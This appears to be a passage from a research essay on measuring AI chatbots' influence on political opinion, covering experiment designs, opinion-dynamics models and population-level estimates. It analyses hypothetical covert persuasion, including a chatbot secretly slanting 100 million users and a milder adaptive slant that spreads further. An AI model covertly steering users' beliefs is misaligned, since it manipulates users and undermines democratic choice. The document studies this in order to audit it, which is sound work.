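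This experiment concerned a single policy, but real slants can cover many issues. Suppose a chatbot moves a user by 0.034 SD in the same political direction on each of 30 issues, and people's views on any two of the issues correlate at 0.2. The average of someone's 30 answers varies about half as much between people as a single answer does. The same shift therefore equals about 0.07 SD of the average, and researchers would need less than a quarter as many people to detect it. A survey of one issue could miss a measurable shift in users' general political outlook.

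The size of each push may also change with use. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged true and fake items with and without help from a persuasive AI over four weeks. The researchers think the AI may have become more persuasive over time. Participants' accuracy on new items without the AI fell steadily, which could have made them rely on it more. This evidence is tentative, but if people do come to trust the AI more, *e* grows and the first eight weeks understate the later effect. The pushes could also weaken, because people may get used to a chatbot's usual arguments and be moved less by each repetition.

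Few studies have followed the same people through repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data on 770 Italian adults in four waves of persuasive conversations, with persuasion measured after each session, so researchers can check whether later conversations persuade people more or less than the first. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 Americans to one of three kinds of AI or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters over three weeks, and the researchers asked participants every week how much they preferred AI to people for advice. A long experiment on political influence could include the same weekly question and test whether people whose preference for AI grows also become easier to persuade.

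### Holdout groups

A company can run a much longer experiment on its own users. It keeps a small, randomly chosen share of them, the holdout group, on a fixed version of the chatbot for a year while everyone else receives updates. It then surveys both groups several times about the same issues. News and elections affect both groups alike, so any difference in their average beliefs beyond chance comes from the updates.

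This design can't detect a slant that the old version shares with its successors. Measuring the system's full influence requires a group that doesn't use it, and those people have to agree to give up something they find useful.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) shows that researchers can run experiments in which people give up AI assistants for short periods. The study randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop for either 14 days or one day, and invited them to another survey two weeks after the end. It was about well-being, but the same design could measure political beliefs. Of 7,900 people screened, 2,895 were eligible. Among other things, they had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to stop for $40 a week. This kind of experiment can't measure AI's influence on people who would refuse that offer, and they may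 be the ones who rely on AI most.

Some members of a holdout group, who are asked to stay off AI, will use a chatbot anyway. If 20% of the group keep using it as before and are affected as much as everyone else, the measured difference will be 80% of the true effect. Removing them from the analysis would be worse, because they probably differ from the people who stayed off AI. Researchers should compare the groups as originally assigned, record how much each person used AI, and plan for a larger sample, which in this example means about 56% more people.

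Keeping some users on an old version also raises an ethical problem, because it may deny them safety improvements as well as new features. A company could reduce this problem by applying urgent safety fixes to both groups, but the comparison would then no longer measure the effect of those fixes.

### Staggered releases

A company can measure an update's effect without withholding it from anyone for long by dividing users into groups at random and giving each group the update on a different date. Suppose group A gets the update in January and group B gets it in March. By the end of February, support for a tax has risen by 1.2 points in group A and 0.7 in group B. The news accounts for the 0.7 points common to both groups, and the update accounts for the other 0.5 in group A. The company can measure the full effect only until the last group gets the update, because after that it has no unexposed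 group for comparison.

With several groups, the company can also measure how the effect builds up, because on a single date some people will have used the new version for one month, some for two and some for three. If their shifts compared with the last group are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.88 points, the simple model fits with *r* at about 0.5. If they are 0.5, 0.95 and 1.36 points, *r* is about 0.9. As a separate check, the researchers could return one random group to the old version and measure how the shift fades.

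The order of release has to be random. If the company starts with its most enthusiastic users, or with a country holding an election, the groups' beliefs could diverge for reasons unrelated to the update. Releasing by region is easier to organise than releasing by individual, but people in one region share local news, so their answers are not independent. If differences between regions account for only 1% of the variation in belief, and researchers survey 500 people in each region, they need about six times as many people as they would by randomising individuals.

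### How many people a long experiment needs

For two equal groups of individuals, the number of people required in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* SDs, using the usual 5% significance test, is about:

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

For the covert chatbot's effect of 0.034 SD, this gives about 13,600 people per group. Adjusting for an earlier measure of the same belief multiplies that number by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two measures. With a correlation of 0.8, the multiplier is 0.36, and the requirement falls to about 4,900 per group. Even with this adjustment, an experiment the size of the eight-week one would have only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, assuming its groups were equal in size.

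The correlation usually falls as the gap between surveys grows, because people's circumstances and opinions change. If it dropped to 0.6 over a year, researchers would need about 8,700 people per group. They also have to recruit extra people to make up for those who leave. At the 82% return rate in the follow-up on partisan chatbots, they would need to start with about 6,000 people to get 4,900 completed surveys.

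Measuring how an effect fades takes more people than detecting it at the start. If half of a 0.034 SD shift remained after another month, the groups would differ by 0.017 SD. Even with the correlation at 0.8, researchers would need about 19,600 people per group to detect that difference.

Paying 4,900 people $40 a week to stay off AI for eight weeks would cost nearly $1.6 million, before the cost of surveys. A large AI company could avoid this expense by keeping that many users on an older version while others get the update. Its main difficulty would be getting enough people to answer the surveys. If one user in twenty completed them, the company would have to invite 98,000 people in each group to get 4,900 responses. It would also need to check that the update had not changed who replied, since people who enjoy the new version might be more willing to answer the company's questions.

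## Modelling how beliefs spread from users to other people

People in a holdout group, or on a paid break from AI, still talk to people who use it. Someone who has never opened a chatbot may hear a chatbot's case for the tax from a brother who asked about it last week, or read it in a post that a colleague wrote with AI help. The resulting changes in belief are the spillover part of the total influence.

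### Why comparing users with non-users gives the wrong answer

Subtracting one group's change from another's works only if nothing given to one group reaches the other. *Social Influence and Opinions* (Friedkin and Johnsen, 1990) develops a model of opinion change for situations in which people's outcomes are "not independent", and people form opinions about a tax in such situations.

In the tax example, the 2 million users were 0.4 points more in favour at the end of the month and had passed on another 200,000 person-points. If all of that went to the 8 million non-users, they moved by 0.025 points on average. An auditor who compares the two groups finds a difference of 0.375 points. Multiplying this by 2 million users gives 750,000 person-points, but the true total is 1 million. The comparison treats the non-users' shift as something that would have happened anyway, so it subtracts that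 shift from the users' effect and also leaves it out of the total.

The error grows as people talk more. If users and non-users influenced each other until they had the same average opinion, the difference between them would be zero, however much the chatbot had changed everyone's opinions. Random assignment doesn't solve this, because people in a holdout group still talk to users. Researchers can capture more of the spillover by randomising whole towns or regions, so that most of the people someone talks to are in the same group. As with staggered releases, this takes many more participants, so researchers often estimate spillover with a mathematical model instead.

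### Three models of opinion change

The simplest one is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of people's current opinions, including their own. Suppose Ann rates the tax at 40 and Ben rates it at 60. Ann gives 30% of the weight to Ben's opinion, and Ben gives 10% to Ann's. After one round they are at 46 and 58, and eventually both settle at 55, closer to where Ben started because he gives Ann's opinion less weight than she gives his. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) shows that a group always reaches agreement in this model if, for every pair of members, there is a third person to whom both give some weight.

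Real populations rarely agree completely. Friedkin and Johnsen explain lasting disagreement by letting outside conditions, such as a person's circumstances, keep affecting their opinion after the discussion starts. In the usual version, everyone keeps some attachment to their first opinion:

new opinion = *g* × first opinion + (1 − *g*) × weighted average of current opinions

Here *g* is between 0 and 1 and can differ from person to person. In an example from Hegselmann and Krause, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, and the third ignores everyone else. The group settles at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Under DeGroot averaging with the same weights, all four would end at 75, because the third person never moves and the others keep moving closer to 75.

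Bounded confidence models explain disagreement by assuming that people ignore opinions too far from their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, everyone moves to the average of all opinions within a fixed distance of their own. They simulated 625 people with opinions spread at random between 0 and 1. With a distance of 0.01, 38 separate opinions survived. With 0.15 there were two camps, and with 0.25 everyone agreed. In the version in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), people meet in random pairs, and each moves part of the way towards the other if their opinions are already close enough. The number of large camps is roughly 1 divided by twice the distance, so a distance of 0.1 gives about five.

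### Adding an AI that everyone hears

Any of these models can include an AI system as a source that everyone hears and whose opinion never changes. In the DeGroot model, everyone eventually adopts the AI's opinion, however little weight they give it. If people give it 2% of the weight, the gap between their average opinion and the AI's halves about every 34 rounds. The same reasoning implies that a newspaper with a fixed editorial line would eventually convert all its readers, which is implausible. The Friedkin-Johnsen model is more plausible here because people keep giving some weight to their initial opinions.

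Its prediction is easy to derive if everyone hears the average opinion of the whole population, a simplification called a mean-field approximation. Let *a* be the weight people give the AI, whose opinion is *u*, and *w* the weight they give other people. The remaining weight, 1 − *a* − *w*, goes to their first opinion, which averages *s*. Once opinions have settled, the average *m* no longer changes from one round to the next, so:

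*m* = *a* × *u* + *w* × *m* + (1 − *a* − *w*) × *s*

Moving the *w* × *m* term to the left and dividing by 1 − *w* gives:

*m* = (*a* × *u* + (1 − *a* − *w*) × *s*) / (1 − *w*)

Suppose *a* is 0.02, *w* is 0.5, the AI fully supports the tax (*u* = 1) and people start fully opposed (*s* = 0). The average settles at 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04. If nobody influenced anyone else, it would settle at 0.02, so conversation doubles the AI's direct effect. The average rises to 0.02 in the first round, 0.03 in the second and 0.035 in the third, because people pass on half of each increase in the next round.

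In general, the shift from *s* is *a* × (*u* − *s*) / (1 − *w*). The direct shift is *a* × (*u* − *s*), and 1 / (1 − *w*) is the multiplier. The share of the total shift that comes from other people is *w*. The last column below applies the multiplier to the tax example, where the direct shift, averaged over all 10 million adults, is 0.08 points.

| Weight on other people (*w*) | Multiplier | Rounds to reach 90% of the final shift | Average shift in support for the tax |
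|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 2 | 0.10 points |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 0.16 points |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 | 0.40 points |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 | 0.80 points |

These figures apply only if people keep asking about the tax, which renews the direct shift every round. If they all stopped, the shift would shrink to a fraction *w* of its previous size each round.

### Who talks to whom

In this model, if everyone mixes freely, comparing users with non-users measures only the AI's direct effect on users and misses the influence that then spreads from person to person. Suppose one person in five uses the AI and the other numbers stay the same. On a scale from 0 to 100, users end up 2.4 points higher than they started, non-users 0.4 points higher, and the population 0.8 points higher on average. The difference between users and non-users is 2 points, which equals the direct effect. Averaged over the whole population,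 that comes to 0.4 points, half the true shift.

If users talked only to other users, they would move by 4 points and non-users wouldn't move at all. The population average would still rise by 0.8 points, but comparing users with non-users would now show the full effect. Real populations are somewhere in between, because people who use chatbots tend to know others who do. An auditor can't correct the comparison without knowing how much the two groups mix.

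The mean-field version also treats everyone as equally influential. Friedkin and Johnsen's full model gives the total effect of each person on every other, including effects that pass through intermediaries. In that model, a chatbot that persuades a popular local journalist has more effect than one that persuades someone with few contacts. The make-up of the group can also matter. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation in which a neutral AI had a considerably stronger effect in groups of like-minded people than in mixed ones, probably because like-minded people would otherwise have reinforced each other's views.

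### When a milder slant has more effect

In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the shift in people's opinions is proportional to the distance between the AI's opinion and their initial opinions, so halving that distance halves the AI's influence. In bounded-confidence models, halving the distance can increase the AI's influence, because people ignore opinions too far from their own.

Suppose three people hold opinions at 30, 50 and 70, and each considers only opinions within 25 points of their own. If an AI is at 100, all three ignore it and settle at 50. If it is at 80, only the person at 70 considers it at first. That person's opinion stays high enough to pull the other two upwards. By the fifth round all three are within range of the AI, and from then on they move towards 80. The people at 30 and 50 would have ignored the AI if they had been alone, and they come within its range only because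 the person at 70 influences them.

A chatbot that adapts to its users may spread a slant more widely than one that gives everyone the same strong opinion, because it can stay within the range of opinions each person will consider. An auditor who measures the effect of a strong slant and scales it down to estimate the effect of a weak one might therefore get the direct effect on users right but the spillover to other people wrong.

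### AI that edits what people tell each other

Non-users also read text that other people wrote with an AI's help. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had nine language models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed. Google's Gemma 3, for example, made posts more favourable to every topic it was tested on except atheism. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately with the shift it introduced (*r* = 0.41), so asking a model for its views is a poor way to predict how it will change the views expressed in other people's posts.

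Tsirtsis and colleagues then added this kind of editing to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. An AI that moves every post a little towards its own position acts as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion never changes. In the mean-field version, their equations reduce to the formula above. If people give 48% of the weight to their first opinion and 52% to the posts they read, an AI that moves each post about 4% of the way towards its own position has the same effect as a chatbot with *a* = 0.02 and *w* = 0.5. In simulations on real social network data, small biases in posts also grew into a much larger shift in average opinion. Nobody in this model asks the AI a question, so counting political conversations would not detect any of this influence.

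### When the AI learns from its users

So far we have assumed that the AI's opinion stays fixed, but companies train new models on text and feedback from people whom earlier models may have influenced. The effect on total influence depends on what the AI learns.

If the AI only repeats the population's average opinion, *u* equals *m*, and the formula gives *m* = *s*. Average opinion doesn't move, but people end up closer together than they would without the AI, because each gives more weight to the average. With *a* = 0.02 and *w* = 0.5, a spread of 12.5 points without the AI would fall to 12. If the AI's opinion is half its own fixed position and half the population's average, the final shift in the earlier example is about 0.02 instead of 0.04.

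The final shift is larger if the AI always stays a fixed distance *b* ahead of its users, because it moves each time they do. The shift is then *a* × *b* / (1 − *a* − *w*). When people give the AI only 2% of the weight, this is barely more than a fixed AI would cause. If they give it 30%, with *w* still at 0.5, and it stays 10 points ahead, average opinion moves by 15 points, compared with 6 points if the AI had stayed 10 points from where people began. Retraining on users' opinions is therefore a bigger concern when people rely heavily on the system.

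An AI can also learn more from some people than from others. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) extends the DeGroot model by adding an AI that trains on the population's beliefs and feeds a summary back to the population. The training data change how much each person's initial information counts in the final consensus. If supporters of the tax write most of the text, the AI gives their views extra influence over what everyone else believes, even if it summarises its data perfectly.

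### The lock-in study

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, the source of the earlier evidence on falling diversity in people's messages, examines a feedback loop of this kind. In its mathematical model, people repeatedly make noisy observations of an unknown quantity and report their beliefs to an AI, which combines them and sends the result back. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from these overconfident beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

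With *N* − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁) and how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂). The group eventually finds the truth if (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ is 1 or less. Above 1, it settles on a false belief that further observations can't correct, because the repeated early evidence outweighs them. With 100 people, trust slightly above 0.1 in both directions is enough to lock in a false belief.

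Whether an AI with millions of users crosses this threshold depends on how it combines their reports. An AI that treats a million reports as a million separate pieces of evidence would cross it easily. One that averages them gives each person about a millionth of the weight, so the product is roughly λ₂, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own observations. The paper similarly notes that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. The theorem doesn't establish how far the false belief is from the truth, and the model leaves out conversations between people.

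The researchers also simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played a trusted authority that read all their statements and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In a 200-round run about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, opinions started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and ended around 0.9. Plain averaging would have left them near 0.5, so the language model must have moved them when it summarised or revised the statements.

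The evidence from real use comes from 837,989 WildChat conversations with 167,062 users. The researchers arranged the concepts in people's messages into a tree and measured diversity as the typical distance between two randomly chosen concepts. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at all three dates when the site switched to a new version of a model (p < 0.05).

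To allow for changes in who used the site, the researchers also followed the most active 1% of users individually. Diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but the fall was statistically significant on only two, and not on the paper's main measure (p = 0.07). The paper calls this evidence preliminary and the cause of the drops still uncertain. New versions answer differently from old ones, and people's next messages respond to those answers, so diversity could have dropped even if the new versions had learned nothing from users. In that case, the chatbot would have influenced users without a feedback loop. The paper suggests a stronger test, in which a browser extension alters chatbot answers for randomly chosen people.

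### An experiment with small human networks

In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) studied 1,265 people around the 2024 US presidential election. Participants used a five-point scale to rate how much they believed a political statement. Some then saw responses from three other participants. The rest saw responses from two other participants and one from an AI that knew whether the statement was true and adapted its argument to the reader. Everyone could then revise their rating and choose three of six respondents to follow. The process ran for three rounds.

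People with the AI moved 0.35 points towards the truth on average, compared with 0.10 for people without it. About 70% followed the AI at least once. They also followed people with more accurate beliefs, whose average error was 1.55 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.02 in the control group. This suggests that an AI may change whom people listen to as well as what they believe, a spillover that the three models leave out when their weights are fixed.

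The second comparison is not quite even, however. Proma and colleagues left the most accurate source out of each person's average. For someone who followed the AI, this removed the AI and kept both of the people they followed. For someone in the control group, it removed the most accurate of the three people they followed. If ratings were spread evenly and people chose at random, dropping the best of three would raise the average error from 2.0 to 2.6. The exclusion could therefore explain a good part of the 0.46-point gap.

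The experiment also didn't measure spillover to non-users, because everyone in the treatment group had their own AI. Measuring it would require a network that includes both people with an AI and people without one.

### Why the weights are hard to estimate

The multiplier depends on *w*, which is hard to estimate from ordinary survey data. Friends often agree because they chose each other or read the same news, so a statistical model can overestimate how much they influence each other. An error in *w* changes the multiplier most when *w* is large. Estimating *w* as 0.3 when it is really 0.2 raises the multiplier from 1.25 to 1.43, but estimating it as 0.9 when it is really 0.8 doubles the multiplier.

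Different models can also fit the same data. The Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts the outcome of 60, 60, 75 and 75 in the four-person example, but that outcome is also stable under bounded confidence if people ignore anyone 15 or more points away. If an AI at 100 then joins the discussion, the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicts that everyone who gives it weight will move up, while bounded confidence predicts that nobody will.

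Average opinion over time also can't distinguish spillover from build-up within each person. If people retain half of each shift from one month to the next, average opinion follows the same curve as it would if they retained nothing and *w* were 0.5. Only spillover would also change the opinions of non-users.

### Simulated people have biases of their own

Simulations with language models seem to offer a way round these problems, since researchers can run them as often as they like and record every exchange. But the simulated people bring the model's opinions with them. Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025), in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, had pairs of simulated people discuss 12 topics for five rounds, using six different models. They separated the effect of the discussion from three biases:

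- topic bias, a pull towards the model's own default opinion
- agreement bias, a tendency to agree with a statement however it is worded
- anchoring bias, a pull towards the opinion of whoever spoke first

In all six models, topic bias explained more of the changes in opinion than any other single factor. The effect of the discussion was relatively larger in GPT-4o mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, partly because opinions in those models moved very little overall. Agreement bias was strong in Llama and reversed in Qwen. Opinions moved mostly in the first round or two.

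Two simulated people can therefore reach the same opinion because they run on the same model, without either persuading the other. This could also explain some of the convergence in the lock-in simulation, where a single model played both the public and the authority. The choice of model also matters in larger groups. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) ran the same debate on the same networks with two different models and got different patterns of opinion change.

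Researchers can check for this by running the simulation again without the AI source and subtracting any drift that remains. They should also repeat it with several models. Even then, the result describes how language models respond to each other, and only data from people can show whether people respond the same way.

### What a spillover estimate can be used for

An auditor can use these models to give a range for the average shift. In the tax example, values of *w* from 0.2 to 0.8 put it between 0.10 and 0.40 points. The auditor should report the 0.08 points of direct influence separately, because an experiment can measure them, while the rest depends on the assumed value of *w*. If even 0.40 points would be too small to matter, the auditor doesn't need to know *w* more precisely. But if the conclusion changes within the range, the auditor has to measure spillover.

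The most direct way to measure this spillover is to randomise twice. Researchers take many existing groups, such as workplaces or villages, and randomly decide what share of each group gets the AI, then randomly choose which members get it. The spillover is the average difference in belief between people without the AI in groups where many have it and people in groups where nobody does. In the mean-field model, dividing the spillover by the whole group's average shift gives *w*. When one person in five was a user, the figures above were 0.4 and 0.8 points, so *w* is 0.5.

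Under the earlier assumptions, detecting a shift of 0.4 points would take nearly 12,000 people in each arm. The actual number would be higher because members of a group influence one another. Researchers could make the shift larger by giving the AI to more people in each group. They could also exaggerate the AI's slant, as when measuring a single conversation, if they check that spillover grows in proportion to the slant.

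## Estimating the effect on a whole population

Someone who has estimated exposure, effect per conversation, persistence and spillover still has to combine them into a total and decide how far to trust it. Media researchers have estimated such totals for television and social media. Some compare places that received a new source of news with places that didn't. Others measure a message's effect on a few thousand people and multiply that effect by the number of people who saw the message.

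### Fox News and the persuasion rate

The conservative US cable channel Fox News launched in October 1996. Local cable companies added it at different times, partly depending on when their parent company signed a deal, so neighbouring towns with similar politics often differed in whether they could watch it. In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) used these differences to study the channel's effect on voting in 9,256 towns in 28 states, about a fifth of which had the channel by November 2000. Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it.

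Cable companies may have added Fox News in towns that were already becoming more conservative, which would bias the estimate of its effect. DellaVigna and Kaplan tested for this and found that having the channel in 2000 did not predict changes in the vote from 1988 to 1992 or from 1992 to 1996, before it could have had any effect.

About 35% of households could get Fox News in 2000, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimate that it raised the Republican vote share nationally by 0.15 to 0.2 percentage points, or about 200,000 votes. That is roughly a twentieth of the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans in their sample, but the election was so close that they think the effect was probably decisive.

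To compare Fox News with other kinds of persuasion, they calculated a persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, define this as the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already persuaded. In its simplest form:

persuasion rate = difference in outcome / (difference in exposure × share not already persuaded)

Suppose a leaflet about a tax reaches 40% of people in one town and nobody in another. Support for the tax starts at 50% in both towns, then rises to 52% in the town with the leaflet. The persuasion rate is 0.02 / (0.4 × 0.5), or 10%.

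The Fox News calculation also corrects for people who don't vote. The result depends heavily on who counts as a viewer:

| Definition of a viewer | Persuasion rate, comparing towns in the same congressional district | Persuasion rate, comparing towns in the same county |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers watching in the past week | 3.4% | 8.3% |
| Recorded at least one full half-hour in a diary | 11.6% | 28.3% |

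The diary definition gives rates about 3.4 times as high because it divides the same change in votes by fewer viewers. Either rate gives the right total when multiplied by an audience counted under the same definition. Multiplying the diary rate by the number of people who remembered watching would overstate the total by a factor of 3.4. The same mistake is easy to make with chatbots, where "exposed" could mean that a person used the chatbot at all, asked about the issue, or read the whole answer.

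The persuasion rates may be too high because, according to *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, the usual formula often overstates the share of people whom a message persuades. But the total may be too low. About 2.6% of people in towns without Fox News on cable still watched at least half an hour a week, possibly by satellite, and comparing towns with and without the channel on cable leaves out its effect on these viewers.

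Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) confirmed the approximate size of the 2000 effect with new data. They also found that the effect had grown by 2008, as the channel's audience increased and its slant became more conservative. An estimate for a chatbot would also need updating as its audience and slant changed.

Fox News also raised the Republican vote by about 0.7 points in Senate races that it hardly covered. DellaVigna and Kaplan interpret this as a general shift in political outlook. A total that included only the issues a source discusses would miss such a shift.

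### Vaccine posts on Facebook

Nearly everyone in the US could use Facebook by 2021, so researchers couldn't compare towns with and without it. Allen, Watts and Rand instead multiplied exposure by effect in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024). They defined a post's impact as a combination of "exposure and persuasive influence" (VaccineNation, *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*).

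Researchers first ran experiments on 18,725 people to measure how much different stories about COVID-19 vaccines changed people's intention to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a harmful effect was how strongly a story implied that vaccines were a health risk. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of 13,206 links, and combined these predictions with the number of times Facebook users had seen each link.

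Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged posts that encouraged doubts about vaccines, such as an accurate report of a healthy young person who died after being vaccinated, were less persuasive but much more widely seen. Many came from mainstream news sources (MIT Sloan, 2024). Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the unflagged posts had 46 times as much impact overall as the flagged ones. By that estimate, removing every flagged post would have eliminated only about 2% of the combined impact.

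Checks for false claims in chatbot answers could miss most of the influence in the same way. However, the Facebook calculation assumes that a story has the same effect on someone scrolling through Facebook as on a participant in an experiment, who may read it more carefully. The Fox News study avoids this assumption. The Facebook calculation also measures intentions, so the researchers' estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans could have been vaccinated without this content required another assumption about how often people act on their intentions. That made the estimate exploratory.

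### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments

Researchers working with Meta randomised what people saw on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) reduced the amount of content from like-minded sources by about a third for some of the 23,377 Facebook users in their experiment. Over three months this had no detectable effect on eight measures of attitudes, including political hostility and opinions of the candidates. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) showed people posts in chronological order instead of letting an algorithm choose. That changed what people saw and how long they spent on the platforms, but did not significantly change their polarisation or political knowledge.

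Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the election. Their study included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Donald Trump, but the evidence did not meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

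These results give good reason to doubt that a large change in exposure must produce a large change in attitudes. But they don't measure the platforms' total effect on the country, because each experiment changed individual participants' feeds or access while their friends, local newspapers and politicians carried on as before. Effects built up over years of use could also survive six weeks without an account.

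### A worked estimate for 100 million users

Suppose that a chatbot covertly argues with its 100 million users about an economic policy, and that 1% of them would agree to an open conversation. In the eight-week field experiment described earlier, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found that covert persuasion changed answers to a yes-or-no question by 1 percentage point, and a single open conversation changed them by 21.

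| | Covert persuasion | Open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People to whom the effect applies | 100 million (all users) | 1 million (1% of users) |
| Average effect | 1 point | 21 points |
| Changed answers | 1,000,000 | 210,000 |

The covert chatbot therefore changes almost five times as many answers as the open conversations, although its average effect is a twenty-first as large. The open conversations would change as many answers if 4.8% of users had one.

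The 21-point effect applies only to people who have the conversation, so it must be multiplied by their share of users. The 1-point effect is already an average over everyone assigned to the covert chatbot, including people who never raised the topic. If the topic came up for 20% of them, the effect on those people was 5 points, and 20 million × 5% is again 1 million. Multiplying the 1-point average by 20% would count exposure twice and reduce the total to 200,000.

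Exposure matters if the topic comes up more or less often for real users than it did for participants. If the policy came up for 20% of participants but is now in the news and comes up for 40% of users, the estimate doubles to 2 million, provided the effect on each person exposed stays the same. An experiment should record how many participants received the arguments as well as the average effect across all participants.

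### Changed answers and average opinion

A million changed answers may barely change average opinion, because the covert chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. If 55 million users support the policy and 45 million oppose it, a 1-point effect in both groups turns 550,000 supporters into opponents and 450,000 opponents into supporters. The number of supporters falls by 100,000, from 55% to 54.9% of users.

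With an even split, support wouldn't change. A campaign that held its open conversations only with opponents of the policy could gain all 210,000, more than twice the covert chatbot's net effect in this example.

Both totals also count survey answers rather than votes. Someone can change their mind about an economic policy and still vote for the same party. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) does report that conversations with AI have sizable effects on political behaviour as well as attitudes. But how many votes change when a million people change their opinions depends on how much the issue matters to them, which the calculation leaves out.

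### Carrying the uncertainty through

The estimate of 1 million changed answers is imprecise. With rounding alone, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 points, or 500,000 to 1.5 million answers. Under the earlier assumptions about the experiment's sample, the 95% interval is roughly −0.5 to 2.5 points, so the total could be as high as 2.5 million, or the persuasion could have backfired and shifted 500,000 answers in the opposite direction.

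The effect of the open conversations is better known than the number of people who would have them. The total falls to 21,000 if the share of users is 0.1% instead of 1%, and rises to just over a million if it is 5%.

The covert effect was measured over eight weeks of use, so it already allows for some fading of the earliest arguments, but the open conversation's effect needs a separate discount. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month, which would reduce 210,000 to between about 76,000 and 88,000. In the 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, the effect on one question shrank by a similar proportion, from about 13 percentage points to about 5 after five weeks, but 57% of the effect on their broader index of immigration attitudes remained.

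When several uncertain numbers are multiplied together, taking the lowest value of each gives too pessimistic a range, because the errors are unlikely all to go the same way. If the errors are independent, an auditor can combine them by squaring the logarithm of each uncertainty factor, adding the squares and taking the square root. Suppose the share of users could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, the effect by a factor of 1.2, and persistence by a factor of 1.5:

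√((ln 3)² + (ln 1.2)² + (ln 1.5)²) ≈ 1.19

The combined factor is e^1.19, or about 3.3. Dividing and multiplying the central estimate of 84,000 changed answers after a month (210,000 × 0.4) by this factor gives a range of about 26,000 to 275,000. Multiplying the three factors directly would have given 5.4.

The calculation also shows which measurement to improve. Knowing persistence exactly would reduce the combined factor only from 3.3 to 3.0, so a better estimate of how many people have these conversations would be far more useful than another follow-up survey. This method doesn't work for the covert effect because its interval includes zero. For that effect, the auditor can have a computer draw thousands of plausible values for each number, multiply each set, and report the range of results.

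### The cost of reaching a voter

The 1% in the worked example is an assumption, and much of the dispute over AI's real influence is about how high that share could go. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on making participants view the messages. Chen and colleagues (2025) used their distinction between receiving and accepting a message to estimate a campaign's cost per persuaded voter.

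For advertisements, the researchers started with the 5-point effect that remained after about a month in their survey experiment. People pay less attention to advertisements in real life, so they asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive outside a survey. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used 1%, which left an effect of 0.05 points. At $50 for every 1,000 times an advertisement is shown, each persuaded voter costs $100.

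They then spent about $200 on Meta advertising to recruit people to talk to a chatbot, which produced 55 conversations at $3.68 each, including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $2.64, and recruiting through Prolific, the paid research website, cost $2.39 per conversation. With a 5-point effect, each persuaded voter cost between $48 and $74.

The chatbot's apparent cost advantage depends on treating the two methods differently. Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertisements to 1% of its survey value but left the chatbot's at 100%, a limitation they acknowledge. If advertisements kept 14% of their survey effect, the experts' median, a persuaded voter would cost about $7. If the chatbot's effect also fell to 14%, its cost per persuaded voter would rise to roughly $340 to $530. Which method is cheaper therefore depends on the discounts, which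 nobody has measured.

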